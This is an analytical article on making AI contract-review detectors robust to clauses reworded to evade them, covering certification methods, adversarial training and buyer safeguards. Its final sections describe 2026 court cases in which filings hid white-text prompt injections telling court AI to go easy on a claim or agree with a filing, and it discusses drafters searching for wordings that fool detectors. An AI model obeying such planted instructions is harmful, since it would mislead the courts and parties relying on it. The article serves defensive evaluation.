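In randomized smoothing, software makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each copy, and takes the majority answer. Because the method doesn't examine the inside of the network, it works with any model, including one that a vendor offers only as a service.

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, altered the copies by replacing most of the words with blanks. Suppose a clause has 60 words, and each copy leaves six random words visible. The proof that a few substitutions can't change the majority answer goes as follows:

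1. Let *p* be the share of all possible copies of the original clause in which the model reports a change-of-control clause.
2. A drafter replaces *d* of the 60 words. Pair each copy of the original with the copy of the new text that leaves the same six positions visible.
3. If none of the replaced words is visible, the two copies are identical, so the model gives both the same answer.
4. The answers can therefore differ only in pairs where at least one replaced word is visible. The share of such pairs is

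   *Δ = 1 − C(60 − d, 6) / C(60, 6)*,

   where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*.
5. In the worst case, the model reported the clause in all of those copies of the original and reports it in none of their partners. The share for the new text is then at least *p − Δ*.
6. If *p − Δ* is above 0.5, the majority still reports the clause, whichever *d* words the drafter replaced and whatever the new words are.

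There are about 50 million ways to choose six words from 60, so nobody calculates *p* exactly. Zeng and colleagues classified 5,000 random copies and used the results to compute a 95% confidence lower bound on *p*. If the model reports the clause in about 4,535 of the 5,000, the lower bound is 0.90. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty.

| Words replaced | Share of copies that show at least one (*Δ*) | Minimum share that reports the clause (0.90 − *Δ*) |
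|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The certificate covers four substitutions but not five. Even if the model reported the clause in every copy, it would cover only six.

Zeng and colleagues used a less strict formula, *p − βΔ*, where *β* is the share of copies in which the detector finds the clause, among those that show at least one replaced position. They estimated *β* from randomly chosen positions, found it very close to *p*, and used *p* in its place. With *β* = 0.9, the formula gives 0.52 for the example clause at five substitutions, so the clause would pass. But a drafter replaces the words that the detector depends on rather than words at random. The detector may find the clause in almost every copy that shows those words, which would put *β* near 1. The stricter calculation in the table is safe for any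 choice of positions.

In the journal version, published under the same title, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) hid 90% of the words in short news items and certified at least half of the texts against five substitutions, using the generous formula. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 91.1%. Hiding only 40% of the words raised accuracy to 96.2% but gave certificates for just one substitution. For film-review sentences, certificates covered at most two substitutions, and the model couldn't learn the task with 90% of the words hidden. Any few words of a news item are often enough to show its topic, but the verdict of a review may depend on a single word. A right to terminate can also depend on one word, such as "not".

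A real rewording changes far more than four words. The licensor's clause has 66 words originally and 49 in the version without the word "control". Turning the first into the second takes at least 40 single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions. The masking certificate covers only substitutions, and even one added word voids it, so it does not apply to this rewording.

### Other sets of permitted changes

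Nearly all published certificates for text date from 2019 to 2024 and cover classifiers that are now old. The certificates differ mainly in which rewordings they allow the drafter to make.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) lets the drafter replace every word, but only with a listed synonym. Its smoothing method makes random copies of the text by swapping each word for one of up to 100 related words. A word and its synonym share most of their related words, so the copies of the original and reworded texts overlap heavily, which limits how much the classifier's vote across the copies can change. On film reviews, the method certified correct answers for 87.35% of texts using BERT, a model too large for interval bounds.

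The results depend heavily on the number of related words. With a smaller network, 20 related words gave an accuracy of 88.5% on unaltered reviews and a certified accuracy of 65.6%. With 100, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000, accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped to 67.5%, because the copies had too little in common with the original. The 2022 paper on causal intervention found a larger loss of accuracy in its own comparison, where SAFER added some robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 96% to 82%.

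*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) was the first to offer certificates for inserting, deleting and reordering words as well as for synonyms. With BERT on news items, its certified accuracy reached 93.6% for insertion and 94.6% for deletion. These high figures don't mean that a drafter could delete any word without changing the answer.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) explains why, for any text longer than two words, Text-CRS certificates do not cover even one insertion or deletion at an arbitrary place. Text-CRS measures a deletion partly by how far it moves the other words. If someone deletes the first word of a 60-word clause, the other 59 words each move up one place and the gap moves 59 places to the end, for a total of 118. Text-CRS can certify a total of at most 60 for that clause.

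CERT-ED itself deletes words at random instead of blanking them out. If it deletes each word with probability *q*, the chance that all *d* changed words disappear from a copy is *qᵈ*. With two possible answers and a vote of at least *p* for the original one, the certificate covers *d* edits of any kind if

*p − (1 − qᵈ) ≥ 0.5*.

With *p* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.9, this gives four edits, the same number as masking, but the edits can now include insertions and deletions.

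By the same formula, a proof covering 40 edits with a vote of 0.90 would require *q* to be about 0.987. The average copy of a 66-word clause would then keep less than one word, and more than 40% of the copies would be empty. No detector can recognise a clause from so little text, so better training would not extend the proof to 40 edits.

In experiments on five collections of texts, the median certificate ranged from two edits for short news items and film reviews to eight for long satirical and real news articles. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. For e-mails, deleting 99% of the words gave a median certificate of 25 edits, but accuracy dropped from 98.0% to 84.2%. On short news items, the same deletion rate left accuracy at 25%, no better than guessing among four topics.

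*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) covers changes to single characters. Its method gives the most that inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the winning answer's lead over the runner-up. If the lead is 2.5 and one character can change it by at most 1, the answer is safe against two changes. That guarantee doesn't cover replacing "terminate" with "end", which takes at least six character edits. The calculation takes a single pass and needs no sampling, but it works only for convolutional networks, not for transformers, the design behind current language models.

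| Method | The drafter may | Texts | Right on unaltered texts | Certified | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Replace every word from a list | Film reviews | 81% | 74.2% of texts | 0.005 seconds |
| SAFER, small network | Replace every word from a list | Film reviews | 88.1% | 81.2% of texts | – |
| Zeng and colleagues | Replace any words | News items | 91.1% | Five words for half the texts | 4.0 seconds |
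| CERT-ED | Insert, delete or replace any words | News items | 93.3% | Two words for half the texts | 2.4 seconds |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Insert, delete or replace any characters | News items | 74.8% | 38.8% of texts for one character, 13.9% for two | 0.01 seconds |

The times come from different machines, and the two longest are the CERT-ED paper's measurements of both smoothing methods with 90% of the words removed. CERT-ED took 5.8 seconds for an article of about 385 words, which is roughly the length of one window in Tekin's extractor. That extractor needed about 34 windows per contract for each question, so checking 2,000 contracts for one clause type would take about 110 hours on the same chip. The method would also need adapting, because it certifies a label for a text, whereas an extractor returns a passage.

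Smoothing could in principle apply to a prompted language model too. But the published methods train the model on texts with most of the words missing, which the user of a commercial model usually can't do. The 5,000 runs per text would also be expensive. If one run on a contract costs five cents, certifying the answer would cost $250.

### Why free paraphrase resists proof

No certificate published in 2025 or 2026 appears to cover either free paraphrase or a language model that reads a whole contract. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to document-ranking software, which is close to the retrieval step in contract review, but it assumes that the attacker changes relatively few words. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) observes that existing work uses paraphrases mainly to test whether a model's answers stay consistent. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that larger models usually give more consistent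 answers to paraphrased questions, but that gaps remain.

One obstacle is that nobody can list all the permitted rewordings. Interval bounds and SAFER require an advance list of which words may replace which. A lawyer who has written 50 versions of a clause can write another with a different sentence structure, and the proof for the first 50 does not cover it.

A general rule could replace the list of permitted rewordings, but it would have to decide which texts have the same legal effect. That is a legal judgment that depends on the rest of the contract and the governing law. Software could use an entailment model as the rule, but the proof would then cover every rewording the model accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

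Zeng and colleagues and the CERT-ED paper both allow any change up to a certain number of words, whether or not it alters the meaning. This creates a conflict with accuracy. Suppose a detector correctly reports "the Licensor may terminate" and correctly ignores "the Licensor may not terminate". Its answer changes after one inserted word, so no valid certificate for this clause can cover even one arbitrary insertion. If a certificate covers four arbitrary substitutions, the detector must still report the clause after somebody replaces "may" with "cannot", so the certificate proves that the detector gives a wrong answer. The CERT-ED paper acknowledges that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, such as judging film reviews.

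Permitting enough edits to cover real disguises would make this conflict worse. Making 40 arbitrary edits to a 66-word clause can produce the version without "control", but it can also produce clauses about notices, deliveries and insurance. An accurate detector can't give the same answer for all of them.

Moving a passage counts as many edits, even if its wording stays the same. If a drafter moves a 30-word trigger from clause 17.2 to clause 3.4, that is 30 deletions and 30 insertions. The move can also put the trigger and the right to terminate in different chunks, and a certificate for the model's answer to one chunk does not cover how the software splits the contract. One sentence inserted near the start can shift every later chunk boundary.

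### What narrow certificates still exclude

Certificates for small changes are still useful, because small changes have defeated many classifiers. In the SAFER experiments, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of an undefended BERT model on film reviews from 91% to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of answers as correct for every combination of listed synonyms, so no search within those lists could lower accuracy nearly as much. Some of TextFooler's substitutions change the meaning, but a buyer would still prefer a detector that word swaps cannot defeat.

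To evade such a detector, a drafter has to restructure the clause or use words outside the lists. That takes more legal skill than running a program, and the result may be easier for the other side's lawyer to notice.

A median certificate of six edits, which CERT-ED reached for e-mails, would cover the three-token insertions in the attack on the detector of unfair terms. It would not cover the eight-token insertions, which did much more damage. Among CERT-ED's main results, only the longest news articles had a median certificate large enough to cover them.

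Unlike a tester, a buyer sees only the wording that the drafter chose, not the familiar clause that it replaced. A certificate can still rule out some rewordings. Suppose a smoothed detector finds no change-of-control clause in a passage, and the certificate for that answer covers four edits. Every text within four edits of the passage then gets the same answer, so the drafter can't have made the passage by changing up to four words of a clause that the detector would have reported. The passage could still contain a clause that was reworded more heavily, or one that the detector would have missed even in its original wording.

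This protection may cause more missed clauses than it prevents. The earlier detector misses 4% of ordinary clauses and 35% of disguised ones. Suppose a certified version misses only 5% of disguised clauses but 9% of ordinary ones, a 5-point increase about as large as CERT-ED's loss of accuracy on film reviews. If 2% of drafters disguise their clauses, the overall miss rate rises from 4.6% to 8.9%. The certified version misses fewer clauses overall only if more than about one drafter in seven uses a disguise. For e-mails, CERT-ED lost just 0.2 points of accuracy, so the trade-off depends heavily on the task, and nobody has measured it for contracts.

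### Conformal risk control

A buyer who can't get a certificate may be able to get a weaker guarantee, a limit on the average miss rate. Conformal risk control sets the detector's threshold to meet such a limit. It needs only the detector's scores, so it works for models of any size and for whole contracts.

The tester collects *n* contracts that each contain one known change-of-control clause, drawn from the same source as the contracts that the buyer will review. The tester then picks the highest threshold at which

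*(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α*,

where *α* is the target miss rate. The added 1 treats the next clause as a miss in advance. If that clause comes from the same source, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 clauses in the combined group, so its chance of being missed is no higher than the share of misses that the rule allows for the group.

With a target of 5%, the rule allows nine misses in 199 clauses, because 10/200 is exactly 5%, and two misses in 60. With fewer than 19 clauses, even zero misses would not meet that target, and a target of 1% requires at least 99 clauses. There may also be no threshold that meets the target. Tekin's extractor could not reach 90% recall at any threshold on 12 clause types, so a 10% target would probably have been impossible to meet for those types.

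A certificate covers every permitted rewording of one clause, whereas this guarantee holds only on average, over many clauses and over the choice of test contracts. A buyer with an unlucky test set can therefore end up with a miss rate above the target.

The guarantee fails for disguised clauses because it assumes that the next clause comes from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose the rule sets the threshold at 0.40. A licensor with a copy of the detector revises its clause until the score is 0.39, then uses that wording in all its contracts. The detector misses the clause every time, although the calculation was correct for the contracts in the test. Statisticians can adjust the rule for a known change in the source by giving more weight to test clauses that resemble the new ones. Here, the tester would need to know how much more often a hostile drafter uses each wording than an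 honest one does.

If hostile drafters are rare, the overall miss rate can still be limited. Suppose the detector misses at most 5% of ordinary clauses, and 2% of drafters disguise their clauses so well that it misses all of them. The overall miss rate is then at most 0.98 × 5% + 2%, or 6.9%. That limit is useful for planning a review of thousands of contracts, but it gives no assurance about any single contract, such as a licence that produces a fifth of the company's revenue.

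The tester can strengthen the guarantee by counting a contract as a miss if the detector misses any of its disguised versions. With the 60 contracts and six kinds of disguise from the earlier test, the rule then gives the highest threshold at which no more than two contracts have a version that escapes. A licensor who knows the threshold and chooses the best of six such disguises would succeed in at most 5% of new contracts on average. This bound holds only if the new contracts come from the same source as the 60 and the licensor's versions resemble the ones the tester's lawyers wrote. The guarantee would not cover a seventh kind of disguise, and the lower threshold would give the buyer's lawyers more irrelevant passages to read.

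## Reducing the number of disguised clauses that get through

A buyer cannot get proof that a detector will catch a clause however it is reworded, but it can fix some of the causes of misses. The right measure depends on the cause. No published study appears to have tested these measures on disguised change-of-control clauses, so the evidence comes from related tasks, and most of the costs below come from worked examples.

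### Asking what happens if the company is sold

A prompt that asks for "change-of-control clauses" encourages the model to look for text that resembles one. The user can describe the event instead and ask what follows from it:

> Someone buys all the shares in the Licensee without asking the Licensor. What may the Licensor do afterwards that it could not do before, and what must the Licensee do? Quote every passage on which the answer depends, including definitions.

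The user repeats the question for the other four events in the lawyers' checklist, such as a purchase of the parent. In a sixth question, the user asks for every way the agreement can end early and what triggers each one. The answer could reveal the right hidden in the definition of "Term" even if the model never connects that right with a sale.

*ACORD* gives some support for this, because GPT-4o ranked change-of-control clauses better when the request described mergers and stock sales than when it only named the clause. Kancelaria Skarbiec recommends narrow questions for another reason. A request to assess a contract's risks tends to produce a general impression, which reassuring language can easily influence, while a lawyer can check a list of events against the text.

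At five cents per reading, asking six questions about each of 2,000 contracts costs $600. The lawyers' time costs more, since they will also have to dismiss the ordinary assignment terms that the broader questions flag.

A drafter who expects these questions can tie the right to something that normally follows a sale. For example, the licensor might be able to terminate if the licensee's results no longer appear in the consolidated accounts of its parent, Northfield Holdings. To catch this, the model has to use the fact that a parent stops consolidating a subsidiary once it has sold it. But the licensor can't terminate under this wording if somebody buys Northfield itself, so disguising the right also weakens it.

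### Training on reworded clauses

A developer can also train a detector on rewordings it has missed, a method called adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that measured how much harder human attackers had to work after this training. The experiment used a program that read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a filter that had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The filter was a DeBERTa model, from the same family as the best CUAD extractor of 2021.

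The researchers attacked the filter in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the filter scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter let through, which added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

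Two other contractors checked each new attack on the finished filters, and a third settled disagreements. The average time a contractor needed to find a failure roughly doubled.

| | Original filter | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 44-minute figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 31 to 67 minutes. Performance on ordinary stories did not get worse. The remaining failures also seemed milder, often implying an injury instead of describing one, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per filter.

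The training did not remove the failures, and the researchers could still find more blatant ones than the contractors did. Attacks that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so three rounds of training had left most of the original weaknesses in place. At 44 minutes per failure, a person would find about ten in a working day. The licensor needs only one, though it may take longer to find because the wording must also keep the clause's legal effect.

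People wrote 6,396 of the training examples. If lawyers spent half an hour on each of that many clauses, they would need about 3,200 hours, which would cost between $1.6 million and $2.9 million at the rates Hendrycks and colleagues reported. A vendor could spread that cost over many customers, but a single law firm could hardly justify it.

Newer studies are not much more encouraging. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked text classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, including classifiers of spam and film reviews. At every model size, the attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually disappear.

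Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. One attack succeeded on almost every film review against the smallest model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. These attacks added a string of tokens to the end of a text, which is very different from redrafting a clause.

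Training against one kind of attack may not help against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score passages. In the models that re-sort search results, inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised its score in 21.1% of cases. Training on such insertions reduced this to 0.2%. Word swaps chosen with access to the model succeeded 97.9% of the time before that training and 100% of the time after it.

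Training these models to give paraphrases similar scores left the figure for inserted sentences at 21.1%. It helped so little overall that Tamber and colleagues left it out of their combined method, which was generally the strongest. This doesn't settle whether paraphrase training would help a clause detector, because the study didn't test paraphrases meant to fool the models, and its attacks were meant to raise a passage's score, whereas disguising a clause requires lowering it.

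A developer should train the detector on several kinds of disguise and keep one kind out of training. If the detector still misses that kind, it has probably learned the other disguises rather than the legal effect. The clauses for the final test must come from contracts that were not used in training, or the detector may recognise them. Developers can also usefully report how much effort it takes to find the next failure. Ziegler and colleagues measured this effort in minutes, while *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures it in computation, which suits a drafter who automates the search.

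### Giving the model the definitions

When Wu and Xiao tested retrieval on CUAD, the selected passages usually lacked the relevant definition. The simplest remedy is to give the model the whole contract. If the software has to split the contract, it can add to each chunk the definitions of all the defined terms used there, and of any defined terms that appear in those definitions.

The second method can require the model to read more text than the first. If the software splits a 20,000-word contract into ten chunks and adds all 60 of its 50-word definitions to each chunk, the model reads 30,000 extra words, or 50,000 in total. Adding only the definitions each chunk needs would reduce the total, but reading the contract whole takes only 20,000 words.

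Giving a model the whole contract carries a different risk, because models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text. For the most valuable contracts, a buyer can run both methods and have a lawyer look at every difference between the results. That still costs far less than an hour of the lawyer's time.

Software that inserts definitions usually finds them by their capital letters or quotation marks, so a drafter can hide a definition by using neither. In the earlier example with clauses 3.4 and 17.2, "out of date" has a special meaning but looks like ordinary English, and only a model that reads both clauses can connect them. A drafter can also put the definition in a separate document, such as a policy on the licensor's website. The software should then report that a document is missing, rather than that it found no clause.

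### Sending unfamiliar passages to a lawyer

All the measures so far are meant to detect dangerous clauses. A buyer can also identify the harmless ones. Lawyers approve standard texts for notices, governing law, payment and so on. The software then compares every passage with these texts, and a lawyer reads whatever does not match. This could catch a disguise that nobody has thought of.

Say 2,000 contracts contain 100 passages each, and a lawyer needs one minute for each passage that matches nothing.

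| Contracts | Share of passages that match | Passages left to read | Hours | Cost at $500 to $900 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 95% | 10,000 | 167 | $83,000–$150,000 |
| All 2,000 | 80% | 40,000 | 667 | $333,000–$600,000 |
| The 200 most valuable | 95% | 1,000 | 17 | $8,300–$15,000 |

Review time depends on the share that matches, which nobody appears to have measured for a real data room. It should be high for contracts on the company's own forms. A large licensor will insist on its own form, so the share will be lowest in the contracts that are riskiest for the buyer. One minute is also optimistic for a passage that depends on a definition elsewhere.

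To get around this measure, a drafter would make the clause look like a harmless type. Clause 3.4 resembles an ordinary duty to keep records, and software that sorts passages by general similarity might accept it. Baral found that similarity scores hardly change when a small edit reverses a rule. The software should therefore compare the words themselves, at least in definitions and in clauses about how long the contract lasts, and show the lawyer every departure from the approved text, even though this stricter matching means more passages to read.

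To reduce that work, Kancelaria Skarbiec suggests that the two sides agree on a version of the contract that contains only definitions, rights, duties, amounts and deadlines, and give that version to their software. This would remove reassuring language and padding, but a right hidden in a definition would remain, because definitions stay in.

### Lowering the threshold

A lower threshold catches clauses that scored just below the old one, whatever the reason for the low score, but it also produces more false reports. If the best extractor of 2021 searched a data room with 500 real clauses, the lawyers would have to read about 910 passages to find 400 of them, or about 2,530 to find 450. They would read about 32 more passages for each of the 50 additional clauses.

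Some detectors' thresholds cannot go much lower. Tekin's extractor, with thresholds meant to reach 90% recall, already flagged nearly every contract that had no change-of-control clause.

Ziegler and colleagues set a very strict threshold, and their filters missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories while rejecting about 25% of the harmless continuations. The filter without adversarial training did as well as the others, so the low miss rate was mostly due to the threshold. False reports mattered little in their setting because the program could write another sentence, but in contract review a buyer has to pay a lawyer to read each clause flagged by mistake.

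The low miss rate also applied only to stories that nobody had written to fool the filter. If a licensor can test its wording on the detector, a lower threshold only makes it take longer to find a version that gets through, though it may push the licensor towards wording that a lawyer would question.

A vendor can slow a drafter's search for wording that escapes the detector by hiding the detector's scores and limiting how many versions of one clause a customer may upload. This protection is only partial, because a drafter can open several accounts, and a vendor that has promised to keep no customer documents can't easily recognise repeated versions of the same clause.

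### Using several models

If a contract goes to a lawyer whenever either of two detectors reports a clause, the buyer misses only the clauses that both detectors miss. If each detector misses 5% of clauses and their errors are independent, both would miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That is between two and three clauses in 1,000, compared with 50 for one detector.

Real detectors tend to miss the same difficult clauses. If two detectors each miss 5% of clauses, and the second misses 40% of those the first missed, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. That is eight times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent.

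*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a simple way to model such overlap. Each detector gets a score for each clause,

*Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × V*,

where *U* is how easy the clause is for both detectors, *V* is the detector's own luck, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The detector misses the clause when *Z* falls below a cut-off, which is −1.645 for a miss rate of 5%. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the detectors have nothing in common and 1 if they always fail together.

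| Correlation (*ρ*) | Both detectors miss | Missed clauses in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 25 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 |

Research on language models suggests that the overlap between their errors is often large. In one dataset examined in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. These percentages can't go straight into the table because they measure how often two models that both failed gave the same wrong answer, and a detector can miss a clause in only one way.

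Choosing models that differ from one another may help only a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of deliberately varied models with other groups of similar ability. Models in the varied groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The rule for combining the answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A majority vote would discard a disguised clause that only one model had found, so a buyer worried about misses should send a lawyer every clause that any model flags.

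Flagging a contract whenever either of two detectors flags it can increase false reports. If each detector wrongly flags 10% of the contracts without a clause, the two together wrongly flag between 10% and 20%, and 19% if their errors are independent. Among 1,500 such contracts, that is up to 300 false reports, compared with 150 for one detector.

A tester can count the clauses that both detectors miss. In the earlier example, the detector missed 19 of 54 clauses after a drafter had split each in two. If a second detector also misses 19, including 12 that the first missed, the pair misses 12 of 54, or 22%, compared with the 12% expected if their misses were independent. A drafter who tests each wording on both detectors will get even more clauses past the pair. Pairing two different methods, such as a question about the whole contract and a comparison with standard texts, may give more protection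 than asking two models the same question.

### Protection in the contracts themselves

The purchase agreement can move some of the remaining risk to the seller through a warranty or an indemnity, which both apply however a clause is worded. In a warranty, the seller states that no contract, except those on an attached list, gives anyone a right because of the sale. In an indemnity, the seller promises to repay the buyer's loss if an unlisted contract does.

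The seller may not have found the disguised clause either, and will often offer a warranty only "to the best of its knowledge". Such a warranty gives the buyer nothing if the seller was honestly unaware, so the buyer should ask for one without that phrase. The seller will usually want a cap on its liability and a time limit on claims in return. If the loss of a licence takes $20 million off the value of a company and the cap is $10 million, the buyer bears at least half of the loss. Even with a warranty from the seller, the licensor can end the licence, because it has promised the buyer nothing.

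For the few contracts that matter most, the buyer can ask the counterparty to confirm in writing, before the purchase, that the sale gives it no rights. This is the most reliable method available, and it works even when a clause is disguised. But it also tells the counterparty about the sale and gives it a chance to bargain, so buyers will not want to do it for 2,000 contracts.

A company negotiating a new contract is in a better position, because it can cancel a disguised clause without finding it:

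> Except as clause 14 provides, no change in the direct or indirect ownership or control of the Licensee, and no result of such a change, ends this Agreement or gives the Licensor any right. This clause prevails over all other provisions, including definitions and schedules.

The words "no result of such a change" are meant to cover drafting like clause 17.2, where the licensor could argue that its right comes from an outdated schedule and not from the sale. With those words in the contract, a licensor that wants the right has to ask for it openly in clause 14. The licensor may refuse the whole sentence, but the licensee then knows where to look.

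Kancelaria Skarbiec proposes a different promise, in which both sides agree not to put content addressed to automated systems in their documents. This would cover hidden instructions to a model but probably not a disguised clause.

### How the law treats evasive drafting

Signing a contract generally binds a party to the terms it could have read, even if its review software missed them. The exceptions differ between legal systems, and the outline here follows American law.

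Under the rule of *contra proferentem*, courts read a term against its drafter if it has more than one reasonable meaning, though many do so only after other methods of interpretation have failed. Negotiated contracts often exclude the rule by stating that both sides drafted the text. The rule could help against a careless disguise, but not against clauses 3.4 and 17.2, which have only one reasonable meaning when read together.

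A drafter can get into more trouble for statements about a contract than for the contract itself. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others, and Kancelaria Skarbiec notes that the rule's official comment extends this to partly true but misleading statements. The licensor's lawyer would be making such a statement by writing "our termination rights are in clause 14" while knowing that clause 17.2 contains another. Under the same comment, a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side, so saying nothing about clause 17.2 would usually break no rule. The licensee therefore has a good reason to ask in writing.

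Courts are stricter about secretly changed drafts. Suppose the two sides agree to delete the licensor's right, but the licensor rewords it and puts it back in the version for signature without marking the change. If the licensee signs without noticing and the licensor knows it, a court can correct the document to match the earlier agreement. This remedy, called reformation, requires strong evidence of what the parties had agreed. The licensee should keep every draft and run a word-by-word comparison before signing. The comparison takes minutes and catches the change however it is phrased, but it can't reveal a disguised clause that was already in the first draft.

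Kancelaria Skarbiec argues that existing law could also apply to drafters who mislead review software. Under American tort law, a person who makes a fraudulent statement to a go-between can be liable to the victim who eventually hears it. A court might treat review software as such a go-between, or as an interpreter that the drafter has deliberately misled. No court appears to have done so. The comparison is also imperfect, because the usual go-between repeats a false statement, while a disguised clause states the contractual right correctly and the software misreads it.

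Intent would also be hard to prove, though records could provide the proof. If they showed that the licensor had uploaded 50 versions of a clause to a review product and used the first one it missed, the licensor would struggle to call this ordinary drafting.

### The 2026 rulings on hidden text

Courts in Brazil and the United States have punished people for trying to manipulate legal AI, but both cases involved text that human readers could not see. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, ruled on a claim that contained white text on a white background. Sagin reports in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the hidden text instructed any AI system to contest the claim only superficially and not to challenge the documents. According to the court system's statement in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), the court's AI tool, Galileu, detected the text, blocked it and alerted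 the judge, who checked it himself before acting.

The judge fined the claimant's two lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about 84,250 reais. The defendant had not appeared, so the text had harmed nobody, but the judge held that the attempt was enough to justify a fine. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports that another Brazilian labour court sanctioned a lawyer for a hidden prompt soon afterwards.

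In the Connecticut case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man represented himself. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that he used white three-point type to tell any AI model to agree with his filing, and that the court noticed unusual white space. He called the hidden text an audit of the court's systems. After a warning, he hid more messages, including one hoping the reader couldn't see him. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT, the output was a ruling against him. ChatGPT's answer to a later question was that it had noticed the instruction and ignored it.

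Judge Walter Spader decided the case on 6 August 2026. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes long passages from the decision. The hidden text had no effect because the court does not use AI to review filings, but Spader held that the attempt itself was wrong. He compared the text to a secret communication with the court that the other side cannot answer. He relied on the court's inherent power over its own proceedings because no existing rule covered the conduct, and ordered the plaintiff to file on paper from then on.

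Neither ruling settles the question of disguised clauses. Both courts objected to concealment, and Spader wrote that the plaintiff was free to address AI systems "in plain, visible words that everyone could see and answer". A disguised clause is visible, so the other side can read it and object. The rulings also rest on duties people owe to a court, and two companies negotiating a licence owe each other much less. Finally, the hidden texts were instructions with no legal effect of their own, whereas a disguised clause is a term the parties have signed.

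A licensor's lawyer could cite Spader's words to defend the clause. The licensee could answer that Spader assumed people read visible text, and that a drafter who relies on them not reading it defeats the purpose of openness. I think the licensor would probably win that argument today, unless it had also said something misleading or secretly changed the draft.

### A checklist for buying review software

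A buyer can ask a vendor for the following before relying on its product:

1. The miss rate for change-of-control clauses alone, with the number of contracts tested and the 95% upper limit.
2. The share of contracts without such a clause that the product flags anyway.
3. The attack success rate for each kind of disguise, including one kind that the developer kept out of training, on rewordings that lawyers have checked.
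4. The share of clauses for which somebody with access to the product found a wording that it missed within 1, 10 and 50 attempts.
5. A demonstration that the product finds a right split between two distant clauses, and does not report "the Licensor may not terminate" as a right.
6. A record of the text that the model received for each answer, with a warning about any missing definition, exhibit or other document.
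7. A comparison of the visible page with the text that the software extracts, to expose hidden text. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, recommend this check, and warn that scanned documents can contain a hidden text layer for innocent reasons.
8. Control over the questions and the threshold, and notice before the vendor changes the model.
9. Limits on repeated uploads of nearly identical clauses, and an explanation of how the vendor enforces them.
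10. A trial on the buyer's own contracts, into which its lawyers have put disguised clauses that the vendor has never seen.

If the vendor can't provide the figures in items 3 and 4, the buyer should assume that a determined drafter can get a clause past the product, and should have lawyers read the most valuable contracts in full.
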